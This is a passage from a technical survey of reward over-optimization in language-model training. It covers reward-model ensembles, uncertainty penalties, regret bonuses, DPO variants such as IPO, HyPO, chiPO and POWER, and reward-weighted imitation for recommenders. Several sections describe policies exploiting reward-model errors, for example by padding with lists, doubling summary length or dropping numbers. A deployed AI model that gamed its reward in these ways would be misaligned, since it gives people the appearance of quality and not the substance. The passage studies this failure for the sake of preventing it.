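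Disagreement among the ensemble's five models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores was already much higher at the start of PPO than with clean labels. It then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. Held-out loss did not predict which reward models would be over-optimized. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss was not over-optimized, while others with lower losses were.

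### Errors that ensemble members share

The label errors in this experiment were random, the kind an ensemble can reduce. Each reward model's error on a reply is the sum of a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. If the specific parts are independent, averaging five models divides their variance by five but leaves the shared part unchanged. A variance penalty misses the shared part too, because it depends only on how much the models disagree. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, and every model in the ensemble learns these.

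Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to study the errors that reward models share. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one, like those of Coste and colleagues. They used best-of-n sampling to produce summaries, and a larger model judged these against the starting policy's summaries. Averaging the scores of an ensemble with separate pretraining produced the better summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. Ensembles also did better under a second judge without that training, but its ratings showed more over-optimization in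 PPO than the first judge's did.

Even ensembles with separate pretraining had clear failures. When PPO trained an assistant on the average score of such an ensemble, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so the annotators showed no preference for them. Summaries doubled in length, although annotators had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain a false one.

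Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles fail here because all their members give similar scores. This is a little too strong for the lists, since only three of the five reward models drove the share of lists to about 50% when used alone. The experiment averaged the models' scores, and a more conservative rule might have produced fewer lists. For length, all five models had the same tendency, so no rule for combining them would help much.

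*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result: as an ensemble grows, the optimal policy for its average score approaches the optimal policy for the members' expected score. That is the right policy if the members' errors average out to zero, but adding members does not remove a bias they share.

### Staying close to the reward model's data

Ensemble members may agree on a reply simply because they all extrapolate in the same way. Some repairs therefore measure how far a reply is from the reward model's training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. Let e be the vector of activations that the last layer receives for a reply. The uncertainty of the score is

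U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M is the sum of e·eᵀ over all replies in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the confidence level. M is large in directions where the training replies vary a lot and small in directions they rarely take. If M is 10,000 in one direction and 4 in another, a vector of length one has an uncertainty of b/100 in the first and b/2 in the second.

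Subtracting U from every score would be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the reward model overrates every reply as much as it could, all at once. The errors come from a single set of last-layer weights, so if two replies have opposite vectors, weights that overrate one must underrate the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the weights within a confidence region that give the policy the lowest average score. The penalty is then b · √(ēᵀ M⁻¹ ē), where ē is the average of the replies' vectors. This penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. The full method also compares the policy with a set of acceptable replies to keep it from becoming too cautious.

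Neither penalty corrects for bias in the labels. If annotators consistently overrate long replies, those replies are common in the data and have low estimated uncertainty.

Dai and colleagues discourage individual tokens that are very unlikely under the reward model's training data. They give the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in that data. If the policy writes a token with a predicted probability below 1 in 10,000, the value network learns to assign a very low value (−15) to the position that follows. PPO then makes that token less likely. The value targets for tokens at or above the threshold do not change, whereas a KL penalty penalizes any departure from the reference model.

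They prove that an idealised version of the method improves steadily until it reaches the policy that scores highest on the learned reward while using only supported tokens. Because the theorem concerns the learned reward, it doesn't rule out over-optimization. The restriction is also loose for long texts, since a 100-token reply can pass the test at every step and still have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ under the data model.

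In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a gold model, the gold reward kept rising with this method while it fell with most of the others, including KL penalties and ensembles. The method also worked when 15% of the labels were wrong, though every method then reached a lower gold reward. In a further test, GPT-4o compared replies from two stages of training with those of the starting policy:

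| Win rate against the starting policy | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| PPO with behaviour-supported regularization | 57.5% | 61.5% |

PPO's decline, which the paper calls severe, is only four percentage points and is reported without error bars. The gap of nearly 15 points at step 158 is better evidence for the method.

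### Hedging against regret

The conservative rules so far protect against scores that are too high. Wang and colleagues argue that this can make a policy too conservative, and that training should instead limit the policy's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for the true rewards. Their method assumes that the reward model's absolute errors over all outputs for a prompt sum to at most δ.

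This example uses the same three films, with learned scores of 3, 4 and 5 stars for A, B and C, and sets δ to 2 stars. None of the policies below recommends film A.

| | Chance of B | Chance of C | Largest possible regret | Expected rating if the scores are right | Expected rating if C deserves 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest learned score | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.20 |
| Highest worst-case rating | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
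| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 3.40 |

The worst-case rating falls most when the error affects the film that the policy recommends most often, so the second policy splits its recommendations evenly. The third policy also guards against recommending a better film too rarely. It gives B some probability because B's rating is close to C's, but still favours C.

The evidence for minimising regret rather than maximising the worst-case rating is mainly experimental. The paper proves that minimising regret does at least as well whenever the reward model ranks all outputs correctly, but in that case always choosing the output with the highest score does best, and there is no over-optimization to prevent. In the last column, where the ranking is wrong, the policy with the highest worst-case rating does better than the one that minimises regret.

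For language models, Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a bonus within GRPO. A reply gets a larger bonus if its score is high relative to the probability that the policy already gives it. The assumed error δ grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy, though the training objective has no KL penalty. They tested it against other methods in the same experiment as the PPO and GRPO runs described earlier, averaging over five random seeds:

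| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bonus | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Regret bonus, simpler version | 1.17 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 36 |
| Behaviour-supported regularization | 0.96 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one reply in each group, did worse than plain GRPO. The gain therefore depends on details such as spreading the bonus over several replies.

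The low scores for ensembles are only weak evidence against Coste and colleagues' findings, because the comparison was not a fair test of ensembles. PPO and GRPO used a fine-tuned DeBERTa reward model, while the ensembles combined five other, mostly smaller networks, each trained for a single pass over the data. The researchers also used the gold model to estimate the initial size of the reward errors and tune several settings for the regret method, and then reported the peak gold reward. A developer without a gold model would have to choose those settings and the stopping point in some other way. The stopping point still matters, because with every one of these methods the gold reward could fall once the policy had moved too far.

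## DPO: training on preference pairs without a separate reward model

Policies trained with DPO, like those trained with PPO, tend to improve at first and then get worse. This happens even though DPO, in its usual form, never queries a reward model or samples from the policy during training.

### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

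r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term is called the implicit reward. It is positive for outputs that have become more likely than under the reference policy and negative for those that have become less likely. The second term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves only the difference between two implicit rewards. With w for the preferred output and l for the rejected one, this difference is

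m = β log(π(w)/ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/ref(l)),

and DPO minimises the average of −log sigmoid(m) over the recorded pairs. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores.

Suppose a viewer preferred film B to film A. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. In the earlier example with β = 1, the exact solution lowered A's probability from 0.60 to 0.28 and raised B's from 0.30 to 0.38. The implicit rewards are −0.76 for A and 0.24 for B. Their difference is 1.00, which matches the gap between the films' learned scores of 3 and 4 stars.

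Each training step raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l, with weight β · sigmoid(−m). The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.05 when the policy ranks the pair correctly with m = 3, and 0.95 when it ranks the pair wrongly with m = −3. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could make the language model degenerate.

The factor shrinks as the margin m grows but never reaches zero. If three quarters of annotators prefer w, the average loss is lowest at m = log 3, or about 1.10. If they all prefer w, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so no finite margin is best, whatever the value of β. The same is true of any pair with only one label.

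### Offline and online DPO

Offline DPO uses a fixed set of output pairs, often written by other models and usually labelled by people. In online DPO, the current policy produces new outputs, and a person or a reward model chooses between them. Chidambaram and colleagues used online DPO with a reward model for their recommenders. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, tested offline DPO and an intermediate form, in which the initial policy writes five or ten replies to each prompt and a reward model picks the best and worst as a pair.

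Offline DPO has no reward model that could overrate the policy's new outputs, but it also gets no feedback on them. Online DPO labels new outputs during training, but if the labels come from a fixed reward model, they include its errors, and the policy can learn to exploit them, as in PPO. Each label records only which output won, so once an error is large enough to change the winner, making it larger does no more damage. Fresh human labels could correct such errors. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that online feedback reduces over-optimization, but notes that collecting it is often too expensive.

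### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about whether offline DPO can over-optimize. Dai and colleagues, who proposed behaviour-supported regularization for PPO, call DPO's problem overfitting: the policy fits its training pairs and generalises poorly to new ones. They argue that reward over-optimization "does not arise in this context", because DPO never uses a reward model to score the policy's explorations. Huang and colleagues use "over-optimization" for offline methods too. In their view, it differs from overfitting because it comes from a lack of evidence about alternatives outside the dataset.

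The earlier definition, a rising proxy reward with a falling gold reward, is awkward to apply here. The natural proxy is the implicit reward, but its average over the policy's own outputs is

sum of π(y) · β log(π(y)/ref(y)) = β · KL(π, ref).

This proxy therefore rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference, even if the move is random. DPO also changes the score as it trains, whereas PPO optimizes a fixed one. A more informative test is whether true quality rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows.

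### Quality rises and then falls

In their 2024 study of scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues ran this test on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β and three losses. Besides DPO, they tried IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which differ in how they treat the margin m:

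| Margin m | DPO: −log sigmoid(m) | IPO: (m − 1)² | SLiC: max(0, 1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

IPO pulls the margin back when it overshoots, while DPO's loss keeps falling and SLiC's stays at zero.

GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate served as the gold reward. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower for a given β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization.

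The researchers also tested the 6.9-billion-parameter policies at intermediate points of a single pass through the data. With a small β, which allows a wide KL budget, the win rate peaked after about 25% of the data and then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. Repeated training on the same pairs can't explain a peak this early. For a given model size, the policy's accuracy at classifying preference pairs also showed no clear relationship to its win rate, whichever loss was used. Both results are evidence against treating the problem as ordinary overfitting.

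The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the type of curve they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The win rates therefore rise and then fall, but the fits don't establish which formula is right.

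Length explains only part of the decline. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the win rate at a given divergence but didn't prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Length predicted the implicit reward better in the smaller models, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features.

Dai and colleagues support their view with a comparison in which DPO beat PPO on 62% of prompts. They attribute this to PPO having badly over-optimized its reward model, while DPO had no reward model to exploit. However, a win rate at the end of training doesn't show whether the DPO model had been better earlier. They are right that DPO lacks PPO's loop, in which the model explores new outputs and is reinforced for those the reward model overrates. But quality under DPO still rises and then falls, whatever the decline is called, so a developer has the same reason to stop early.

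### Why the loss leaves the policy underdetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the recorded outputs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible replies. One annotator prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody has compared either with y3. The total loss is

−log sigmoid(m) − log sigmoid(−m),

which is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 1.39. If the reference gives y1 and y2 the same probability, m is zero for every policy that also treats them equally, however little probability they share. The table assumes a reference of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and gold rewards of 1 for y1 and y2 and −1 for y3.

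| Probability of y1, y2, y3 | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 1.39 | 3.82 | −0.80 |
| approaching 0, 0, 1 | 1.39 | approaches 4.61 | approaches −1 |

The paper lists (0, 0, 1) itself as a minimum, but it is only a limit because the log-ratios are undefined there. The policy could move almost all of its probability to y3 even without contradictory labels. If both annotators preferred y1, the loss would depend on the ratio of y1's probability to y2's, which this shift can leave unchanged.

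Training may not reach these bad solutions, even though they exist. If a policy stored a separate score for each reply, a DPO step would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's and leave y3's unchanged. Rashidinejad and Tian object similarly to an earlier proof that DPO fails, because the proof requires parameters to change without any data about them.

But a neural network doesn't store a separate score for each reply, so training on some replies also changes the scores of others. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They first trained it to imitate the preferred sequence in a pair of action sequences, then trained it on that single comparison. Whether they used DPO, IPO or SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences the network had never seen gained substantial probability.

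Song and colleagues describe a simple case in which this kind of generalisation can help. Three replies, y1, y2 and y3, have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy scores each reply by a weighted sum of its features. The reference policy gives each reply a probability of one third. Suppose the data compare only y1 and y2, and annotators prefer y2 by one point of reward, or 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, DPO fits this preference by raising the log-odds of y2 over y1 by 2. This requires shifting weight from the first feature to the second, which also raises y3's score by 2 relative to y2's. The probabilities become 0.02 for y1, 0.12 for y2 and 0.87 for y3.

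Even the preferred reply has lost most of its probability. This step is over-optimization if y3 is worse than y2, but if y3 really is one point better, it gives the optimal policy. This helps explain why developers often see the probability of preferred replies fall during DPO while quality improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate first rose and then fell as preferred replies became less likely, so the drop in probability doesn't by itself indicate failure.

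### What the coverage theorem proves

Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage. Global coverage limits the ratio π(y)/ref(y) for every policy, and local coverage limits it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They assume that the recorded outputs come from the reference policy, that true rewards are bounded and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the learned rewards have a small mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs.

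In their counterexample, the reference policy never produces y3. Suppose DPO's implicit reward, with the correct value of Z included, is 0.1 points too low for both y1 and y2. The mean squared error is 0.01, and the policy predicts every comparison between the two perfectly because the errors cancel. But with β = 0.1, y1 and y2 each have exp(−0.1/0.1), or 37%, of the probability they should have, and the remaining 63% goes to y3.

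A separate reward model with the same errors would do no harm, because subtracting 0.1 from both scores doesn't change the exact solution, and y3 would keep a probability of zero. In DPO the policy is itself the reward model, so an error in the overall level of the covered rewards must move probability between covered and uncovered responses.

The penalised objective for this DPO policy is minus infinity because the policy gives some probability to an output with zero reference probability, which makes the KL penalty infinite. The true reward is still bounded. Real language models give every possible text some tiny probability, so global coverage holds, but with an enormous constant C_glo. The theorem then bounds DPO's shortfall from the best policy by a multiple of C_glo times the square root of the error. Because C_glo is so large, the bound allows a very large shortfall but doesn't prove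 that one will happen.

For reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues also assume that the reward model's scores are bounded for every output and that training finds the exact optimum. Without bounded scores, a reward model could give y3 an arbitrarily high score, and the same counterexample would apply. Developers can enforce the bound by clipping scores, whereas log-ratios in DPO have no natural limit. Even with bounded scores, the KL divergence can reach hundreds of nats, so the guarantee for reinforcement learning may be very weak too. Rashidinejad and Tian also object that the failure proof relies on events whose probability approaches zero.

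### Adding a KL penalty on the policy's own outputs

Song and colleagues propose a remedy based on the theorem, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains the policy on the recorded pairs, as DPO does, but also samples new replies from the policy and applies a KL penalty to them. These replies need no labels, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the policy and the reference. In the example with contradictory labels, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy.

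Song and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, with three random seeds each. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL divergence is much larger than the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where both methods had standard deviations of about 2.4 points. According to the paper, PPO still achieves higher win rates on this task. In a test on general chat, DPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

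### Pessimism about poorly covered outputs

HyPO still relies on KL divergence, which can be small even when a few outputs have become far more likely. Other fixes try to add pessimism, so that the policy avoids outputs whose quality is uncertain given the data.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts from a contest between the policy and an adversary. The adversary picks a reward function that fits the recorded comparisons reasonably well but gives the policy as small an advantage as possible over a baseline policy. The policy tries to do well even so. For a given reward r, the best policy's penalised reward is β log Z, while the baseline's average reward, written in terms of that best policy π, is the baseline average of β log(π/ref) + β log Z. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

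−β · (baseline average of log(π(y)/ref(y))).

The reference probabilities don't depend on the adversary's choice, so if the order of the two players' choices doesn't matter, the whole problem reduces to minimising

DPO loss + ηβ · (baseline average of −log π(y)),

where η sets the strength of the pessimism. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss. If the baseline outputs are the preferred replies in the data, the policy has to keep those replies likely. In the example with contradictory labels, the loss is now lowest when y1 and y2 share all the probability.

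Huang and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail unless the set of possible policies is convex, which roughly means that any mixture of two possible policies is also a possible policy. Large language models don't meet this condition. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the average of π(y)/ref(y) rather than the average of its logarithm. In the earlier example of a strange reply whose probability rose from 10⁻¹² to 1%, the KL divergence was only 0.22 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

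χPO, a method from Huang and colleagues, changes one line of DPO by replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π(y)/ref(y). Suppose β = 0.1 and one output is as likely as it was under the reference policy. To represent a reward one point higher for another output, DPO has to make that output 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, rather than on how well they cover the worst-covered policy. The proof assumes that the replies in the data came from the reference policy.

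### Robust rewards and dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian study what happens when a rarely compared output wins or loses by chance. An output whose reward is one point lower than another's still wins 27% of their comparisons. If the data compare the two only once, DPO may learn to favour the worse output strongly (type I reward hacking). If a good output loses its only comparison, DPO may make it unlikely even though the initial policy rightly favoured it (type II). Rashidinejad and Tian construct cases with three outputs and rewards between 0 and 1 in which many methods fail with a probability of at least about 10%. Type I failures reduce the reward by more than 0.15 points for DPO, IPO and, for small enough β, χPO. Adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't prevent type II failures, which reduce the reward by more than 0.1 points.

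Their own method, POWER, has a similar adversarial objective but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term. In practice, this means dividing each reply's log-probability by its length and adding a supervised loss. POWER provably avoids their type I example but not their type II example. For type II, they add dynamic labels (POWER-DL), which drift during training toward the policy's current preferences. In their model, the labels for rarely compared pairs drift faster than the policy learns, so the policy stays near its initial preference on those pairs. It still learns normally from common pairs. The theorem depends on how often each pair occurs, so it applies only loosely to text data, where almost every pair occurs once.

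The experiments used two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, with prompts from the HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback datasets. The table shows length-controlled win rates (in percent) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is a variant of DPO that normalises for length and has no reference policy.

| | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own replies | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own replies |
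|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

χPO did slightly better than DPO when the initial policy had written the replies, as its theory assumes, and much worse on existing pairs. In those runs the initial policy was weak, so staying close to it was costly. The supervised loss helped in only one of the four settings, though in an experiment by Dai and colleagues it raised DPO's win rate against the starting policy from 65.9% to 70.6%.

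POWER-DL did best throughout, but the table gives only final scores, not quality during training, so it can't show that POWER-DL prevents over-optimization. Length normalisation may account for part of the gain, since SimPO, which also uses it, beat DPO in three settings. The results on mathematics problems are better evidence of robustness, because SimPO lost up to 13.7 points of accuracy compared with the initial policy while POWER-DL never lost more than 0.6.

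### When online training follows DPO

Developers may use DPO first and then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a large β in the DPO stage makes over-optimization more likely in the second stage, even though it keeps the policy closer to the reference during DPO. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version on school mathematics problems against the average score of three small reward models. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

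The paper measured damage by dividing the proxy and true rewards by their respective starting values, then adding up the amounts by which the proxy exceeded the true reward over training. Damage rose with β, from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. The paper calls this trend statistically significant, but three runs in random order would show damage increasing with β one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

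The ranking may be an artifact of the measure. In the run with the smallest β, the difference between the two rewards fell as low as −3 million, probably because the first measured accuracy was zero. The formula would then divide later accuracies by a constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, turning an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. Since negative differences count as no damage, this run would score well almost whenever it answered any question correctly, however the proxy reward changed.

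Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a large β makes the policy's replies less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, where the policy can exploit their errors. But the variety of replies, measured by entropy, was nearly the same in all three versions, and the proof in the appendix implies that entropy rises with β. The replies also moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data as β increased. Disagreement among the reward models grew from 1.80 to 2.09, which fits the explanation. However, the penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious DPO from that of the later penalty.

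## Offline reweighting: imitating logged outputs in proportion to their reward

Offline reweighting is supervised fine-tuning that gives more weight to outputs with higher rewards. Like offline DPO, it does not query a reward model or sample new outputs during training. It learns from individually scored outputs instead of preference pairs, so it suits recommendation logs.

### A weighted imitation loss

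With the logging policy μ as the reference, the exact solution from the first section is

target(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Developers usually can't compute this because they don't know μ, but the log is a sample from μ. The divergence between the target and a policy π, with the target first, is

KL(target, π) = sum of target(y) · log target(y) − sum of target(y) · log π(y).

Only the second sum depends on π. Substituting the formula for the target shows that the best π maximises

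(1/Z) · sum of μ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) · log π(y).

This sum is an average over outputs drawn from μ, so an average over the log estimates it. Dropping the factor 1/Z gives

loss = −average over logged rows of exp(r/λ) · log π(y | x).

The reverse divergence, KL(π, target), contains log μ(y), so minimising it would require a separate model of the logging policy, as Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *AWAC*.

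Chidambaram and colleagues start from a recommender that already imitates the log. Each training step takes a batch of rows, computes the policy's log-probability for each logged item, and multiplies it by exp(r/λ), where r is the item's recorded rating and λ is a constant. It then updates the network to increase the sum of these weighted log-probabilities. The weights depend only on the recorded ratings, so they stay the same throughout training.

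| Rating | Linear weight | exp(r/λ), λ = 1 | exp(r/λ), λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 403 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 2,981 |
| 5 | 5 | 148.4 | 22,026 |

At λ = 0.5, one five-star row counts as much as about 3,000 one-star rows. In *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, Liang and Vlassis (2022) suggest subtracting the highest possible reward before taking the exponential, which keeps every weight at or below 1 without changing these ratios.

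Even if every rating is right, strong weighting makes the policy noisier because fewer rows determine it. According to *Behavioral Denoising* (2026), a study of robot controllers that average recorded actions, averaging independent noise of variance s² with weights g that add up to one leaves a variance of s² times the sum of g². The inverse of that sum is the effective number of rows. For 100 rows spread evenly over the five ratings, it is 82 with linear weights, 43 at λ = 1 and 26 at λ = 0.5. The formula assumes that the noise is independent of the weights, so it covers randomness in which film a viewer picked but not errors in the ratings, because a rating that is too high also raises its row's weight.

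### From robot arms to recommenders

The method comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) trained simulated robot arms to follow a path with little effort. They built on an algorithm that treats rewards like probabilities, so the rewards must be positive. Theirs were negative costs, so they weighted each motor command in proportion to exp(−cost/λ). They set the temperature λ to the weighted average cost, so it falls as the robot improves. In a one-dimensional example, this made learning about four times as fast as with a fixed λ. They computed the cost from a formula, so noisy ratings were not a concern.

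Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, extended the idea to recordings of play by unknown policies, including human replays of a mobile game. Their method, MARWIL, replaces the reward with the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected in that situation. In a car-racing simulator, plain imitation scored 2,710 points per episode, and MARWIL scored between 5,583 and 9,492. The strongest weighting they tried gave the best score, so the experiment doesn't show where stronger weighting begins to lower the score.

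Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, also subtracted a baseline and called it crucial. They capped the weights because occasional very large ones made training unstable. Nair and colleagues replaced recorded returns with a value network's predictions. This let robots learn from less data but made the weights depend on a learned score.

Chidambaram and colleagues return to weighting logged outputs by the observed reward. They leave out the baseline because a recommender that optimizes one suggestion at a time has no later rewards to predict, and because a baseline that depends only on the context cancels in the exact solution. They also analyze noisy ratings.

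### Linear weights

A simpler method weights each output by the reward itself. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, used it to train chatbots to ask clarifying questions. They start from the expected reward of a new policy, written as an average over the log:

expected reward = average of r · π(y)/μ(y).

Any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u. If rewards are never negative, applying this to the ratio π(y)/μ(y) gives

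expected reward ≥ average of r · (1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)).

Only the term r · log π(y) depends on the policy, so maximising the right-hand side is imitation with weights linear in the reward. The two sides are equal when π = μ, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above its value at μ must also have a higher expected reward than the logging policy. The bound loosens as π moves away from μ. If an output becomes ten times as likely, the bound replaces that factor of 10 with 3.3.

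The solution gives each output a probability proportional to μ(y) · r(y). For the three films with logging probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the new probabilities are 0.51, 0.34 and 0.14. The expected rating rises from 3.50 to 3.63, compared with 4.06 for exponential weights at λ = 1.

Linear weights have no temperature, but the zero point of the rating scale has a similar effect. Subtracting three stars from every rating changes the weights to 0, 1 and 2 and the probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which raises the expected rating to 4.40. Such shifts change which policy the weighted loss produces, although Liang and Vlassis treat them as harmless because they don't change which policy has the highest expected reward.

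If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, linear weighting imitates only the successes. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that this corresponds to limiting the policy's chi-squared divergence rather than its KL divergence, with no temperature to tune.

Chidambaram and colleagues object that linear weighting confuses quality with popularity, because a film can have a high probability just because the old system recommended it often. Exponential weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At λ = 1, a film that appears 100 times less often than another must be rated log(100), or 4.6, stars higher to become equally probable, which is impossible on a scale from one to five. At λ = 0.5, it must be rated 2.3 stars higher.

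### Negative weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried standardised rewards. They sampled several conversations for each question, subtracted the average reward from each conversation's reward, and divided by the standard deviation. This reduces the variance of training, but it gives conversations with below-average rewards negative weights, so training makes them less likely.

The trouble is that log π(y) has no lower limit. Once an output has a negative weight, the objective can keep improving forever as the output's probability approaches zero. The lower bound no longer holds either. Mukherjee and colleagues instead limit the approximation error by a term that includes the largest value of

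π(y)/μ(y) − 1 − log(π(y)/μ(y)),

but this grows without limit in exactly the direction that negative weights push the policy.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why the same negative rewards are safer when the policy generates its own training data. As an output becomes unlikely, the policy stops producing it, so training stops pushing its probability down. With a fixed log, training continues to push the probability down because the output stays in the data. The paper also shows that subtracting a positive constant from every reward adds a push away from the logged data as a whole.

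Their remedy multiplies each negative weight by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1, so a negative example has less effect as its output becomes unlikely under π. This worked well on mathematics problems, where the researchers knew μ because they had generated the data with a language model. It can't be used for a recommender whose logging policy is unknown. Discarding the negative examples is stable but wastes information, especially on hard problems where successes are rare.

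Negative weights have a further drawback in recommendation. A viewing history typically appears in the log with only one next film, so making that film less likely moves probability to films that this viewer didn't rate and would probably like less. Exponential weights avoid both problems because they are always positive, but training on a one-star rating still slightly raises the film's probability.

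### Inverse propensity weighting

The inverse propensity correction described earlier can also estimate a new policy's expected reward. It multiplies each logged reward by π(y)/μ(y) and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased as long as the logging policy could have produced every output that the new policy can.

Reweighting logged rewards can give a high-variance estimate of a policy's average reward. For example, if a policy always recommends one film, which makes up 10% of the log and always gets five stars, each row contributes 50 if it has that film and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 15, so estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.1 stars takes 22,500 rows. If the film makes up only 0.1% of the log, it takes 2.5 million rows. For text, the ratio is a product over tokens, so a policy that makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the logging policy does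 has a ratio of about 14,000. Capping the ratio lowers the variance but biases the estimate.

The log may also lack the probabilities for engineering reasons, as Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019) note in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*. Offline reweighting doesn't need them and uses no probability ratios that can become very large, but the policy it learns retains the logging policy's preferences.

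### How much damage can noise do?

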